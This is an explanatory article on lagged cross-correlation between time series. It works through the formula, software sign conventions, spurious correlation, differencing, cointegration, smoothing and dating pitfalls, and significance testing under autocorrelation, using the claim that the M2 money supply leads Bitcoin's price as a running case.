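# Lagged correlation between time series, and what it shows about precedence, cause and future asset prices

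## What a lagged correlation measures

A lagged correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the movements of one quantity match those of another a fixed time later. An analyst shifts one record against the other by some number of time steps, computes the correlation, and repeats this at other offsets. Engineers use the method to find the delay between a machine's input and output, neuroscientists use it to trace signals between parts of the brain, and investors use it to look for quantities that move before prices do. When the best match is at a nonzero offset, people tend to conclude that one quantity leads the other, and often that the leading quantity predicts or causes the other.

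A typical claim is that Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, rises about 90 days after the global money supply does. CryptoSlate's *Global M2 money supply shifted by 90 days predicts Bitcoin price* attributes this claim to analysts on social media. CryptoSlate's *This is how M2 money supply and the dollar REALLY move Bitcoin* supports it with a calculation using M2, a measure of the money supply that counts cash, bank deposits and similar holdings. The calculation pairs each day's Bitcoin price with the M2 figure from 84 days before. Over 203 days the correlation was 0.78, which looks strong, but the writer chose 84 days because it gave the closest match. Using daily changes instead of the price and M2 themselves changed both the lead and the strength of the correlation, giving a best value of 0.16 with M2 ahead by 42 days.

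### Series, returns and correlation

A time series is a list of values of one quantity at successive times, such as a stock's closing price each day. Analysts often convert prices to returns before doing anything else. A return is the proportional change in a price over one period: a stock that closes at 100 one day and 102 the next has a one-day return of 0.02, or 2%. (CryptoSlate's writer used log returns, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two prices. Here that is 0.0198, and for small moves the two versions hardly differ.)

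Correlation measures how consistently two quantities are above or below their own averages together. For each pair of values, the calculation subtracts each quantity's mean and multiplies the two deviations. The product is positive if both values are above average or both below, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The correlation is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the typical distance of each quantity's values from their mean), and it lies between −1 and 1. It picks up only straight-line relations. *Evaluation of Directed Causality Measures and Lag Estimations in Multivariate Time-Series* (Heyse, Sheybani and colleagues, 2021) notes this limit and uses correlation as the baseline for more elaborate methods.

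The lag is the number of steps by which one series is offset from the other. A series can also be offset from itself, and its correlation with its own earlier values is called autocorrelation. Daily temperature is strongly autocorrelated, since a warm day is usually followed by another. A series with no autocorrelation is white noise, and its past values don't help a linear model predict its future ones. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos use the term this way in the section *White noise* of their forecasting textbook. Ruey Tsay uses a stricter definition in *White Noise and Linear Time Series*, which requires every value to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Tsay finds that the monthly returns of IBM stock are close to white noise, but those of a value-weighted stock index are not.

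A stationary series has statistical properties that do not change over time. For practical use, Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and a constant relation between values a given number of steps apart. White noise is stationary, but a series with a trend is not, nor is a random walk, which adds an independent random step to its last value each period. Stationarity matters for correlation because the calculation uses one mean for each series. If the money supply grows all year, its mean is roughly its midsummer level, and almost every later value is above that mean.

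### The formula, and eight values worked by hand

For two series x and y of n values each, the lagged correlation at lag k is

r(k) = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_{t+k} − ȳ) / (n · s_x · s_y)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means, s_x and s_y are the standard deviations (computed with divisor n), and the sum runs over every t for which both values exist. A positive k pairs x with a later y, so a peak at positive k means that x comes first. Stata's *xcorr*, the manual entry for that statistics package's command, has the same convention. The list of r(k) at every lag examined is the cross-correlation function, which analysts usually draw as a bar chart with the lag along the bottom.

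Replacing y with x in the formula gives the autocorrelation, which is the same at k and −k. For two different series, the values at k and −k generally differ, and the difference carries information about direction.

Here are eight made-up values of each series. From the second step on, y roughly equals the previous value of x. Five of the seven values match exactly and two differ by one.

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
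|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| y | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| x − 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| y − 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Both series have a mean of 5, and the squared deviations in each add up to 28. Each variance is therefore 28/8 = 3.5, and the denominator of the formula is 8 × 3.5 = 28.

For r(1), multiply the x deviation at step 1 by the y deviation at step 2, the x deviation at step 2 by the y deviation at step 3, and so on. The seven products are 2, 9, 0, 4, 2, 9 and 1. They add up to 27, and 27/28 is 0.96. The other lags work the same way with different pairings:

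| Lag k | Pairs | Sum of products | r(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | −1 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 7 | 27 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | −0.07 |

The peak is at lag 1, so x moves first and y follows one step later. Someone who computed only the same-time correlation, which is 0.07, would have concluded that the two series were unrelated.

Each step of lag removes one pair of values, and programs handle this differently. The formula above divides by 8 at every lag. By default, the Python library statsmodels divides by the number of overlapping values instead. At lag 1 that number is seven, and 27/(7 × 3.5) is about 1.10, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. The choice makes little difference with thousands of values and a short lag, but it matters when the lag is a large fraction of the record's length. CryptoSlate's return calculation had 162 same-day pairs, and the writer required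 at least 120 at any lag. Since 162 − 42 = 120, the winning lead of 42 days was also the longest lead that the rule allowed.

### Which sign means "x first"

The sign of the lag is a convention that differs between software packages. In the statistical language R, the command is ccf(x, y). R Documentation's *Auto- and Cross- Covariance and -Correlation Function Estimation* defines its value at lag k as the correlation between x at time t+k and y at time t. When x leads y, the correlation therefore appears at negative lags, and the 0.96 from the worked example is at lag −1. The statsmodels version also pairs the later x with the earlier y, but its output includes only lags of zero and above, so the 0.96 does not appear until the user swaps the two series.

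Two similarly named MATLAB commands, crosscorr and xcorr, give the lag opposite signs. In MathWorks' *crosscorr*, a series and a copy of it delayed by four steps produce a peak at lag 4. In MathWorks' *Wavelet Cross-Correlation for Lead-Lag Analysis*, which uses xcorr, a copy delayed by three steps produces a peak at lag −3.

Even official help pages can be inconsistent about the sign of a lag. In Minitab's *Example of Cross Correlation*, an engineer measures sediment at two points on a river. The output's heading says that it correlates Upstream(t) with Downstream(t+k), and the spike of 0.92 is at lag −2. Taken literally, this means the sediment was downstream two days before it was upstream, yet the page concludes that water takes two days to travel from the upstream point to the downstream one. The mistake is easy to catch with a river because the direction of flow is known. With two economic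 series it isn't, and a misread sign would reverse the conclusion about which one leads. A user complained in R-devel's *ccf documentation bug or suggeston (PR#9393)* that textbooks and research papers have no fixed convention either. A simple check, used in the MATLAB examples, is to give the program a series and a delayed copy of it and see where the peak appears.

### Peaks in real data

Peaks in real data are rarely as clean as the one in the worked example. Stata's manual analyzes a gas furnace, with 296 paired readings, taken every nine seconds, of the gas rate going in and the percentage of carbon dioxide coming out. The correlation is strongest at lag 5, at −0.95, so a higher gas rate goes with less carbon dioxide about 45 seconds later. It is nearly as strong at lags 4 and 6, at −0.92 and −0.91, and is still −0.60 at lag 1. The peak is wide because the gas rate changes slowly. Each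 reading is close to the one before it, so the correlation stays strong when the lag is off by one step.

The peak is even flatter for the sun and temperature. BYU-Idaho's *Leading Variables and Associated Variables*, a lesson from a time series course, compares the height of the noon sun over Rexburg, Idaho, with the day's high temperature. The same-day correlation is 0.805, and it rises to 0.909 when temperature is compared with the sun's height 28 days earlier. But every lead from 20 to 35 days gives at least 0.90, so the data show clearly enough that the sun leads but don't support a figure nearly as exact as 28 days.

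Another example in the same lesson uses monthly counts of single-family homes started and completed in the United States, with the trend and seasonality removed. In the sign convention used here, the largest positive correlation is 0.285, with starts four months ahead of completions, but there is also a correlation of −0.318 with completions three months ahead of starts. Heyse and colleagues describe the usual way to estimate a delay as taking the lag where the correlation is greatest in magnitude, which here would make completions the leading series. A builder would choose the positive peak, knowing that a house is started before it is completed, but the correlations alone do not settle the choice.

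Some series reported to lead another still have their highest correlation with it at lag zero. *Web Search Queries Can Predict Stock Market Volumes* (Bordino, Battiston and colleagues, 2012) compared the daily number of Yahoo searches for a stock's ticker symbol with the number of its shares traded. For Nvidia the correlation was 0.79 on the same day, 0.68 with searches one day ahead of trading, and 0.56 with trading one day ahead of searches. Averaged over 87 stocks, the three figures were 0.36, 0.27 and 0.18. The paper concludes that searches run ahead of trading by a day or two, because the correlation is higher with searches ahead than with trading ahead. The second day is doubtful, since at a two-day offset the correlations for Nvidia are 0.47 with searches ahead and 0.46 with trading ahead, and the averages are 0.11 and 0.10.

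MathWorks correlates the daily returns of the NASDAQ and NYSE composites from 1990 to 2001 and gets 0.708 for same-day returns and less than 0.07 for returns a day apart, in either direction. Daily data could not reveal whether one index led the other by a few minutes, because both moves would fall on the same date.

### Five claims that rest on one peak

People use a single peak in a cross-correlation function to support at least five different statements. These statements are easy to confuse, and each needs evidence beyond what supports the earlier ones.

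1. *The series are related.* The peak is higher than two unrelated series of the same kind would produce by luck. For M2 and Bitcoin, this means that 0.78 is more than one would expect from any two things that mostly rose over the same months.

2. *One comes first.* The movements of x match later movements of y better than the movements of y match later movements of x. The dates have to be right as well. *Cross-Correlation Function*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, looks at Colombian coffee import prices and American retail prices, and warns that two indices compiled on different schedules can produce an apparent lead that is only an artefact of measurement.

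3. *The first helps forecast the second.* Someone who already knows the past of y makes better forecasts of y after also learning the past of x. Economists call this Granger causality, after Clive Granger. Coming first is not enough here, because whatever x would reveal may already be visible in y. Heavy trading today, for instance, often means heavy trading tomorrow, whether or not anyone counts the searches.

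4. *The first causes the second.* If somebody stepped in and changed x, y would change. The paper *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* attributes this meaning of "cause" to many philosophers and scientists, and contrasts it with Granger's, which concerns only how much the history of x matters for predicting y. The two can come apart. In *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, another section of their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out that ice-cream sales can give reasonable forecasts of drownings at a beach resort, because hot days bring out both the ice-cream buyers and the swimmers. Heat is the common driver, a third quantity that affects both series. If it affects one sooner than the other, it produces a peak away from lag zero as well.

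5. *Someone can profit from it.* The forecast has to be about a price, reach the trader in time, still work on data that nobody had when choosing the lag, and earn more than the trades cost. Knowing that Nvidia will trade heavily tomorrow is a forecast, but it does not say whether to buy or sell. Profit does not strictly require a cause, since a trader could make money from something like the ice-cream sales for as long as the pattern held. Anyone who buys Bitcoin today because the money supply grew twelve weeks ago is relying on this fifth claim.

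## Preparing the two series

A drop like the one in CryptoSlate's correlation, from 0.78 to 0.16 when the writer switched to daily changes, is common. Two unrelated series that trend or wander will often match closely over any one stretch of time, at lag zero and at most other lags. Careless averaging and dating can also create a false lead or shift a real one by weeks or months. These problems arise before the correlation is calculated, and a significance test on badly prepared series will usually miss them.

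### Unrelated series that match

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, an address to the Royal Statistical Society, Yule (1926) compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, a correlation that high from 46 pairs of unrelated values is more than six standard errors from zero, and the odds against it are many millions to one. Yule dismissed the idea that scientific progress explained both declines. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would vanish over a much longer record, but that didn't explain why such improbable flukes were so common.

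The usual test assumes that each pair of values is an independent draw, but values next to each other in time seldom are. Yule illustrated the problem with two identical smooth waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their same-time correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. Over a short piece of the cycle, however, both waves are nearly straight lines, and the correlation between two straight lines is +1 or −1. Even when the piece covers half the cycle or more, the most common correlations are the ones farthest from the true value of zero. Lagging one series does not help, because two straight lines still correlate perfectly wherever they overlap. One wave does lead the other by a quarter cycle, but the size of that lead cannot be determined from the short piece.

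Yule then replaced the waves with chance. The raw material was a long run of cards from a shuffled pack, with black cards counting as positive numbers and red cards as negative. Adding up the draws one by one gave a random walk. Yule also made a smoother series by adding up overlapping sums of eleven draws, so that its changes were autocorrelated as well as its values. For each kind of series Yule took unrelated stretches of ten values and computed 600 correlations between them. (The first random walks gave erratic results, so Yule repeated that part with numbered counters from a bag, and the table uses the repeat.)

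| Kind of series | Correlations beyond ±0.8 | Beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 12% | 3% |
| Running totals with autocorrelated changes | 58% | 37% |

Yule's explanation is that a stretch of such a series tends to tilt. If it starts well above its average, the next few values are probably above average too, so later ones must be below it and the stretch slopes down. Two tilted stretches correlate positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't. When the changes are also autocorrelated, a rising series tends to keep rising, so each stretch is closer to a straight line and the correlation moves toward +1 or −1. Many economic totals behave like this, including the money supply, which grows in most months at a rate that changes slowly.

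Yule concluded that correlations between random walks vary more widely than the usual formula predicts but "do not tend definitely to mislead". Later results give more reason for concern.

### A longer record does not help

More data doesn't make the correlation between two independent random walks settle near zero, as it does for two unrelated series of independent values. With 10,000 independent values in each series, the correlation is within about ±0.02 of zero 95% of the time. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (2017), Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated that the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks approaches 0.2405 as the record grows, which makes the standard deviation about 0.49. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

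Spurious correlation between random walks is about as large in short records as in long ones. Hassler and Hosseinkouchack (2021), in *Understanding nonsense correlation between (independent) random walks in finite samples*, simulated independent random walks and found an average absolute correlation of 0.42 with both 25 and 400 steps. This happens because a random walk looks similar at every scale. A chart of 400 steps, squeezed to the width of a 25-step chart, is just as tilted.

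Hassler and Hosseinkouchack offer another intuition, that two unrelated walks will by chance move the same way, or opposite ways, for several steps in a row. With 25 steps, there is an 85% chance of at least one such run of four or more. These runs can't be the full explanation, because they also occur in the *changes* of the two walks, which don't show nonsense correlation. The longest run also shrinks relative to the record, averaging about 5 steps out of 25 but about 9 out of 400, while the correlations stay as large. Yule's tilt explains more, because each step of a random walk shifts every later value.

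Ernst, Rogers and Zhou show in *Yule's "nonsense correlation"* that the correlation between two independent series shrinks toward zero as the record lengthens, if each series keeps returning to its average.

A steady trend distorts a correlation more than random wandering does. Johansen (2010), in *The analysis of nonstationary time series using regression, correlation and cointegration*, shows that if two independent random walks both drift upward, their correlation approaches 1 as the record grows, and −1 if one drifts up and the other down. Johansen mentions a standard philosophers' example, Venetian sea levels and British bread prices, which correlate highly because both rose. As a simple check, he suggests recomputing the correlation using the data up to each date in turn and plotting the results to see whether they settle.

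### What this does to regressions

Economists mostly encountered the problem in regression, which fits a straight line predicting one series from another and tests whether the slope differs from zero. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and ran the standard test at the 5% level. The test found a relation in about three-quarters of the trials, when it should have found one in about 5%. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, it found one in 96% of trials, and the average R², the share of variance the regression accounted for, was 0.59. When Granger and Newbold used the changes in the same walks instead, the test found a false relation in 2% to 10% of trials.

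The test statistic for a slope, t, is tied directly to the correlation r and the number of pairs n:

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Analysts usually call a t beyond about 2 significant. A moderate nonsense correlation of 0.49 gives a t of 3.9 with 50 pairs and 39.7 with 5,000. Because r doesn't shrink as n grows, t grows without limit. Ernst and colleagues recount that Phillips proved this in general in 1986. With enough data, nearly any two random walks will therefore appear significantly correlated under the usual test.

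Granger and Newbold point to a warning sign that costs nothing to look up. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which most regression programs print, is near 2 when the errors of the fit have no autocorrelation and near 0 when they have a lot. For single pairs of unrelated random walks it averaged 0.32. They also cite a published regression of British consumption on the money stock and another spending measure for 1947 to 1962. Using the values, the corrected R² was 0.99 and the Durbin-Watson statistic 0.59. Using the changes, the corrected R² was −0.03, meaning that the predictors accounted for nothing. (The correction for the number of predictors can push it slightly below zero.)

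### Taking changes

Differencing means replacing each value with its change from the one before, x_t − x_{t−1}. For a random walk this recovers the independent steps exactly, and the usual theory applies again. The changes in real series are rarely fully independent. In Yule's 300 years of European wheat prices, the autocorrelation was 0.92 at a lag of one year and still 0.53 at forty. For the year-to-year changes, Yule estimated 0.07 at one year and −0.33 at two. These autocorrelations are much smaller, but the changes still aren't white noise.

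Analysts usually convert prices to log returns, because a one-dollar move is 10% of the price of a 10-dollar stock but 0.1% of the price of a 1,000-dollar stock. Log returns also add up correctly over time. If a price goes from 100 to 110 and then to 99, its simple returns of +10% and −10% sum to zero although the price has fallen. Its log returns of 0.0953 and −0.1054 sum to −0.0101, which is the log return from 100 to 99. Analysts difference interest rates and other quantities that can be zero or negative directly, because the logarithm is undefined for those values.

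An analyst has to difference both series, not just one. A smooth cycle rises fastest midway between its trough and its peak, so its change peaks about a quarter of a cycle before its level does. Someone who compares money supply growth with the level of a price is likely to find that money leads, even if the two levels rise and fall together. In a four-year cycle, the lead would be about a year.

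Differencing can create autocorrelation and hide real relations. If a series was already white noise, its neighboring changes have a correlation of −0.5, because each value enters one change with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Differencing also magnifies measurement error, so a slow, real relation between two noisy monthly series can be visible over ten years and nearly invisible from month to month. Granger and Newbold recommend differencing highly autocorrelated series, but they say explicitly that it is not a universal cure, and they suggest fitting the model to both levels and differences and interpreting the two results together.

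Stationarity alone does not make the usual tests safe either. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, the test still gave false positives about twice as often as it should when the changes were autocorrelated. *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, by Granger, Hyung and Jeon, reports the same problem for autocorrelated stationary series and long moving averages, whatever the length of the record. This is consistent with Ernst, Rogers and Zhou's finding that correlations between series that return to their average shrink toward zero as the record lengthens. They shrink more slowly than the test assumes, because autocorrelated values carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

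### When values are legitimate

Two wandering series are sometimes tied together, and analysing only their changes then discards information about how their levels are related. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, call two series cointegrated if each wanders but some weighted difference of them, y − γx, is stationary. Such series can move away from their long-run equilibrium, but they tend to return to it. If short-term and long-term interest rates are cointegrated, for example, each can drift anywhere over the decades, while the gap between them tends to return to its long-run level.

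Johansen writes the simplest case as two equations:

Δy_t = α (y_{t−1} − γx_{t−1}) + e_t
Δx_t = β (y_{t−1} − γx_{t−1}) + u_t

Here Δ means "change in", e and u are independent shocks, and the bracket is last period's gap. α and β measure how strongly each series moves to close it. In one of Johansen's simulations, γ = 1, α = −½ and β = ½. If y is 2 above x, then on average y falls by 1 in the next period and x rises by 1, which closes the gap. If instead β is zero, x does not respond to the gap, and y closes half of it each period on average, so it shrinks from 2 to 1 to ½. In that case x leads and y follows, and a model built only on past changes would leave out the gap, which predicts where y will go.

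Even when two series are cointegrated, the lagged correlation of their values does not show which one follows the other. Over a long record, the correlation is close to +1 or −1 at every short lag, because shifting one series by a few steps changes its values little compared with how far they have moved over decades. To find out, an analyst has to estimate how each series adjusts when the pair departs from its long-run relationship.

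The natural test for cointegration is to fit the best line between the two series and check whether what is left over is stationary. But the fit chooses the γ that makes the leftover as small as possible, so even unrelated series look closer to cointegrated than they are. Granger and Engle used simulations to work out stricter thresholds that correct for this. With those, they found that consumption and income were cointegrated but wages and prices were not. Among M1, M2, M3 and total liquid assets, only M2 was cointegrated with the dollar value of American national output. Since results differed even among these measures of roughly the same thing, a result for one shouldn't be carried over to another, or to another country.

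Even when two series pass the test, the fitted model may not show which one drives the other. Johansen applied the method to annual temperature and sea level from 1881 to 1995 and found one stable relation. Temperature adjusted toward it, closing about 45% of the gap each year, while sea level showed no detectable response. A plot of one series against the other seemed to show one relation before 1940 and another after 1960, so he concluded that the model was too simple. Adding greenhouse gases and aerosols improved the fit, but temperature was still the series that adjusted. Few people would infer from this that rising seas warm the air. The adjustment coefficients describe which series closes the gap, and an omitted variable can affect them as easily as it can affect a correlation.

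Changes are the sensible default for testing a claimed lead between an economic total and an asset price. An analyst who uses the values instead should have a reason to expect a long-run tie between the two series, and should show that the gap between them is stationary.

### Averages arrive late

Analysts smooth noisy series with a trailing average, which replaces each value with the mean of the latest m values. Those values range from 0 to m − 1 periods old, so their average age is (m − 1)/2 periods. The smoothed series therefore lags the original by that amount, which is 15 days for a 31-day average.

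Here is a single hump and its three-period trailing average, taking the values before the start as zero:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of last 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The hump peaks at step 5 and its average at step 6. Using the formula from the previous section, the lagged correlation between x and its own average is 0.12 at lag −1, 0.76 at lag 0, 0.89 at lag 1 and 0.58 at lag 2. So x "leads" by one period, which is (3 − 1)/2, although the second row adds no information to the first.

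With two different series the delay adds to or subtracts from whatever lead is really there. Suppose x truly leads y by 10 days and an analyst applies a 31-day trailing average:

| Series smoothed | Apparent lead of x |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 days |
| Only y | 25 days |
| Only x | −5 days (y seems to lead) |
| Both | 10 days |

These figures are for series that move smoothly. With something close to white noise, such as daily returns, the raw series has the same correlation with its average at every lag from 0 to m − 1, so the peak becomes a plateau. For a 31-day average, the plateau is 31 days wide and only 0.18 high, and chance determines which of those days shows the highest correlation. Smoothing both series equally puts the peak back in the right place, but it also adds autocorrelation and makes chance peaks larger. It is safest to estimate the lag from the unsmoothed series and use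 the averages only in the chart.

Exponential averages, which give the newest values the most weight, also lag behind the data. The common version that trading software labels "N-day" has the same average delay as a plain N-day average, (N − 1)/2 days. A centered average has no delay, but it uses as many later values as earlier ones, so nobody could have computed it on the day.

### Monthly averages and year-on-year changes

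Much data is already smoothed when it reaches the analyst. Many official monthly figures are averages over the days of the month, and differencing doesn't undo this. Changes in averages are positively autocorrelated even when the underlying steps are independent, because a step partway through one interval affects both that interval's average and the next one's. San José State University's notes on the subject contain the derivation, and *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) is an early treatment of the problem. For a random walk averaged over months of 21 trading days, the autocorrelation of the monthly changes is about 0.25.

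Comparing monthly averages with month-end values creates a spurious lead. If one random walk is recorded both by its last value each month and by its monthly average, the two sets of monthly changes correlate at 0.64 in the same month. The correlation is 0.58 when the month-end changes are taken one month earlier than the changes in the average, and zero when they are taken one month later. An analyst who didn't know that both came from one series would report, with strong statistical support, that the month-end series helps to predict the average. The notes advise using values at a fixed point in each interval, such as its end, instead of averages.

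A year-on-year change, which compares each month with the same month a year earlier, is popular because it removes seasonal patterns. In logarithms it is the sum of the last twelve monthly changes, so it behaves like a twelve-month trailing average and lags the monthly changes by 5.5 months. If monthly growth doubles from 0.5% to 1% and stays there, the year-on-year rate takes a full year to climb from 6% to 12%. Comparing year-on-year money growth with monthly returns on an asset therefore makes money appear 5.5 months later than it is. Using monthly money growth and year-on-year returns has the opposite effect, adding 5.5 months to money's apparent lead.

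Using year-on-year changes for both series cancels the delay, but consecutive values share eleven of their twelve months. Even if the monthly changes are white noise, consecutive year-on-year changes have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92. A one-time jump also raises the year-on-year rate for twelve months, after which the rate falls even though nothing new has happened.

### Monthly figures on a daily chart

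A monthly series and a daily price must be brought to the same frequency before they can be compared. Filling in the missing days with a straight line can make the monthly series seem to move earlier than it did. If the money supply is 100 on January 31 and 102.8 on February 28, the line rises by 0.1 a day and passes through 101.4 on February 14, when nobody knew the end-of-February figure. If all of the money arrived on February 25, the line starts to rise more than three weeks too early, and any price that reacted on the 25th will seem to follow money by weeks.

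Carrying the last known figure forward until the next one arrives avoids using future data, but it makes the series half a month late on average, and the daily changes are zero on all but one day each month. Both methods turn twelve numbers a year into 365 rows without adding information. It is usually better to use only the month-end prices from the daily series. This leaves fewer points and can't support a lead as precise as "84 days", which the monthly data couldn't support in daily form either.

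### The date on which someone could know

Official statistics are usually published after the period they describe. Suppose a figure for March comes out on April 25, and an analyst who dates it March 31 finds that it leads a price by 40 days. Anyone using the figure would have had only 15 days to act before the price moved. If the lead had been 20 days, the price would have moved before the figure was published. For claims about forecasting or profit, the right date for a figure is its publication date, and the hour also matters if prices react quickly.

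Dating a figure by the period it describes is defensible when the question is how one variable affects another. Money that banks create in March could start to have effects that month, even if the figure is published later. A lead measured this way describes what happened in the economy, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have traded on it.

Statistical agencies also revise their figures. They publish a first estimate, update it as late reports come in, and sometimes revise years of history when they change their methods or re-estimate seasonal patterns. A series downloaded today is the latest version, which may show 0.6% growth for March when the first release showed 0.2%. Some of that difference may rest on information from May. A backtest on the revised series therefore uses information that was not yet available, which makes the signal look more predictive than it was if the same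 information also moved prices in April. The remedy is to use, for each date in the backtest, the figures as they stood on that date. ALFRED, an archive kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, holds American economic series in this form.

Closing prices with the same date can be recorded at different times in different markets. Tokyo's stock market closes roughly 14 hours before New York's on the same calendar date. If both markets responded instantly and identically to the same news, and that news arrived evenly around the clock, Tokyo's return for a given date would share 10 hours of news with New York's return for that date, and Tokyo's next return would share the other 14. The correlation between daily returns would be 10/24, or 0.42, on the same date and 14/24, or 0.58, between New York's return and Tokyo's the next day. The correlation would therefore peak with New York leading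 by one day, although neither market responded before the other. Rarely traded shares cause a similar illusion, because their last recorded price may be hours or days old.

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, including weekends, and data providers usually end the day at midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), three or four hours after New York's stock market closes. Tuesday's Bitcoin return therefore includes some news that share prices can't reflect until Wednesday, which gives Bitcoin a small false lead. Sampling both markets at the same moment removes this false lead. If only daily closes are available, using weekly returns reduces it, because a few mismatched hours matter less in a week than in a day. If the analyst keeps only the dates that appear in both series, a shift of one row can mean one day or, over a weekend, three.

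## Testing whether a peak is more than chance

Two unrelated series almost never have a correlation of exactly zero, even after an analyst has taken changes and put the right dates on both. A significance test compares the observed correlation with the range that unrelated series would produce by luck. The simplest case is one pair of series at one lag, which the analyst chose before looking at the data. (Picking the highest of many correlations calls for a stricter test.)

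### The usual band

Many programs draw two horizontal lines across the chart of a cross-correlation function, at +1.96/√n and −1.96/√n, where n is the number of pairs. If two series are independent white noise, their correlation has a roughly normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A normal variable falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time, so only about 5% of the correlations between such series fall outside the lines. The lines are at ±0.088 with 500 pairs and ±0.18 with 120 pairs. CryptoSlate's best correlation between daily changes in M2 and Bitcoin was 0.16 from 120 pairs, which is inside the lines even before allowing for the search over lags.

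The band is still correct if only one of the two series is white noise. If both series are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation at a given lag is the average of n products, each pairing one x with one later y. If the products were independent, their average would have a variance of 1/n. But if x and y both tend to stay on the same side of their means for several steps, neighboring products tend to have the same sign, so they cancel less and the average tends to be farther from zero.

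For series that are independent of each other, the correlation between two products j steps apart is ρ_x(j) · ρ_y(j), where ρ_x(j) and ρ_y(j) are the autocorrelations of x and y at lag j. Adding up these terms gives a formula that goes back to the statistician Maurice Bartlett:

variance of r ≈ (1/n) · Σ ρ_x(j) ρ_y(j)

The sum runs over all lags, negative and positive, including j = 0, where the term is 1. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) report in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that Bartlett published a version for the simplest kind of autocorrelation in 1935 and a more general one later.

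If either series is white noise, every term except the one at j = 0 is zero, and the variance is 1/n again. So an analyst can use the ordinary band to test a very smooth predictor against monthly stock returns, provided the returns are close to white noise, as Tsay found IBM's to be. When both series are smooth, as two economic totals or two moving averages usually are, the band is too narrow.

Dividing n by the sum in Bartlett's formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent pairs that would give an equally precise estimate of the correlation. The corrected band is ±1.96 divided by the square root of that number.

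### Two worked cases

In a series where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock, the autocorrelation is 0.9 at lag 1, 0.81 at lag 2, and 0.9 to the power j at lag j. If x and y are both like this and independent of each other, the terms in Bartlett's sum are powers of 0.81, and the sum is (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5. So 500 pairs are equivalent to about 52 independent ones, and the threshold is 1.96/√52, or 0.27.

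Other autocorrelations give very different results, again with 500 pairs:

| Lag-1 autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample size | Correct threshold | False positives with the ±0.088 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 0.11 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 52 | 0.27 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 26 | 0.39 | 66% |

A longer record doesn't reduce these false-positive rates. The threshold shrinks as n grows, but the spread of the correlations shrinks with it, because the effective sample size stays the same fraction of n. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues confirmed this in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) by simulating pairs of independent series of increasing length. The usual tests kept giving too many false positives.

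In the second case, an analyst correlates 120 monthly readings of the 12-month changes in two series whose monthly changes are independent white noise. The autocorrelation of the readings is 11/12 at a lag of one month and falls by 1/12 with each further month, reaching zero at lag 12. The squares of 11/12, 10/12 and so on down to 1/12 add up to 3.51. Bartlett's sum is 1 + 2 × 3.51, or about 8.0, and the effective sample size is 120/8.0, or about 15. The threshold is therefore 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the usual band.

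So ten years of such data give about as much information on the correlation as 15 independent pairs. If the correlation is 0.35, the usual test, which treats all 120 monthly pairs as independent, gives a t of 4.1. Chance would produce a t at least that large about once in 10,000 tries. With 15 pairs, the t is 1.3, and chance would produce one at least that large about once in five tries.

Autocorrelation can also make the uncorrected test too strict. If one series has positive autocorrelation and the other tends to reverse from step to step, some terms in the sum are negative, and the effective sample size can exceed n. Cliff and colleagues simulated this with autocorrelations of 0.3 and −0.8, for which each pair counts as about 1.6 independent pairs under Bartlett's formula. When they added a weak real link between the series, the uncorrected test detected it in 5% of trials and the corrected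 test in 16%.

### Correcting the sample size

The most direct remedy is to replace n with the effective sample size:

1. Estimate the autocorrelations of each series.
2. Set them to zero beyond some cutoff lag.
3. Multiply the two series' autocorrelations at each positive lag, add up the products, double the total and add 1.
4. Divide n by the result, and use the answer in place of n in the band or the t formula.

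The second step is necessary because estimated autocorrelations at long lags are mostly noise, and the combined noise from hundreds of them can outweigh the real autocorrelations. Some analysts keep only the first quarter or fifth of the lags. Afyouni and colleagues choose the cutoff from the data, dropping the first lag at which the autocorrelation is no longer significantly different from zero and all lags after it.

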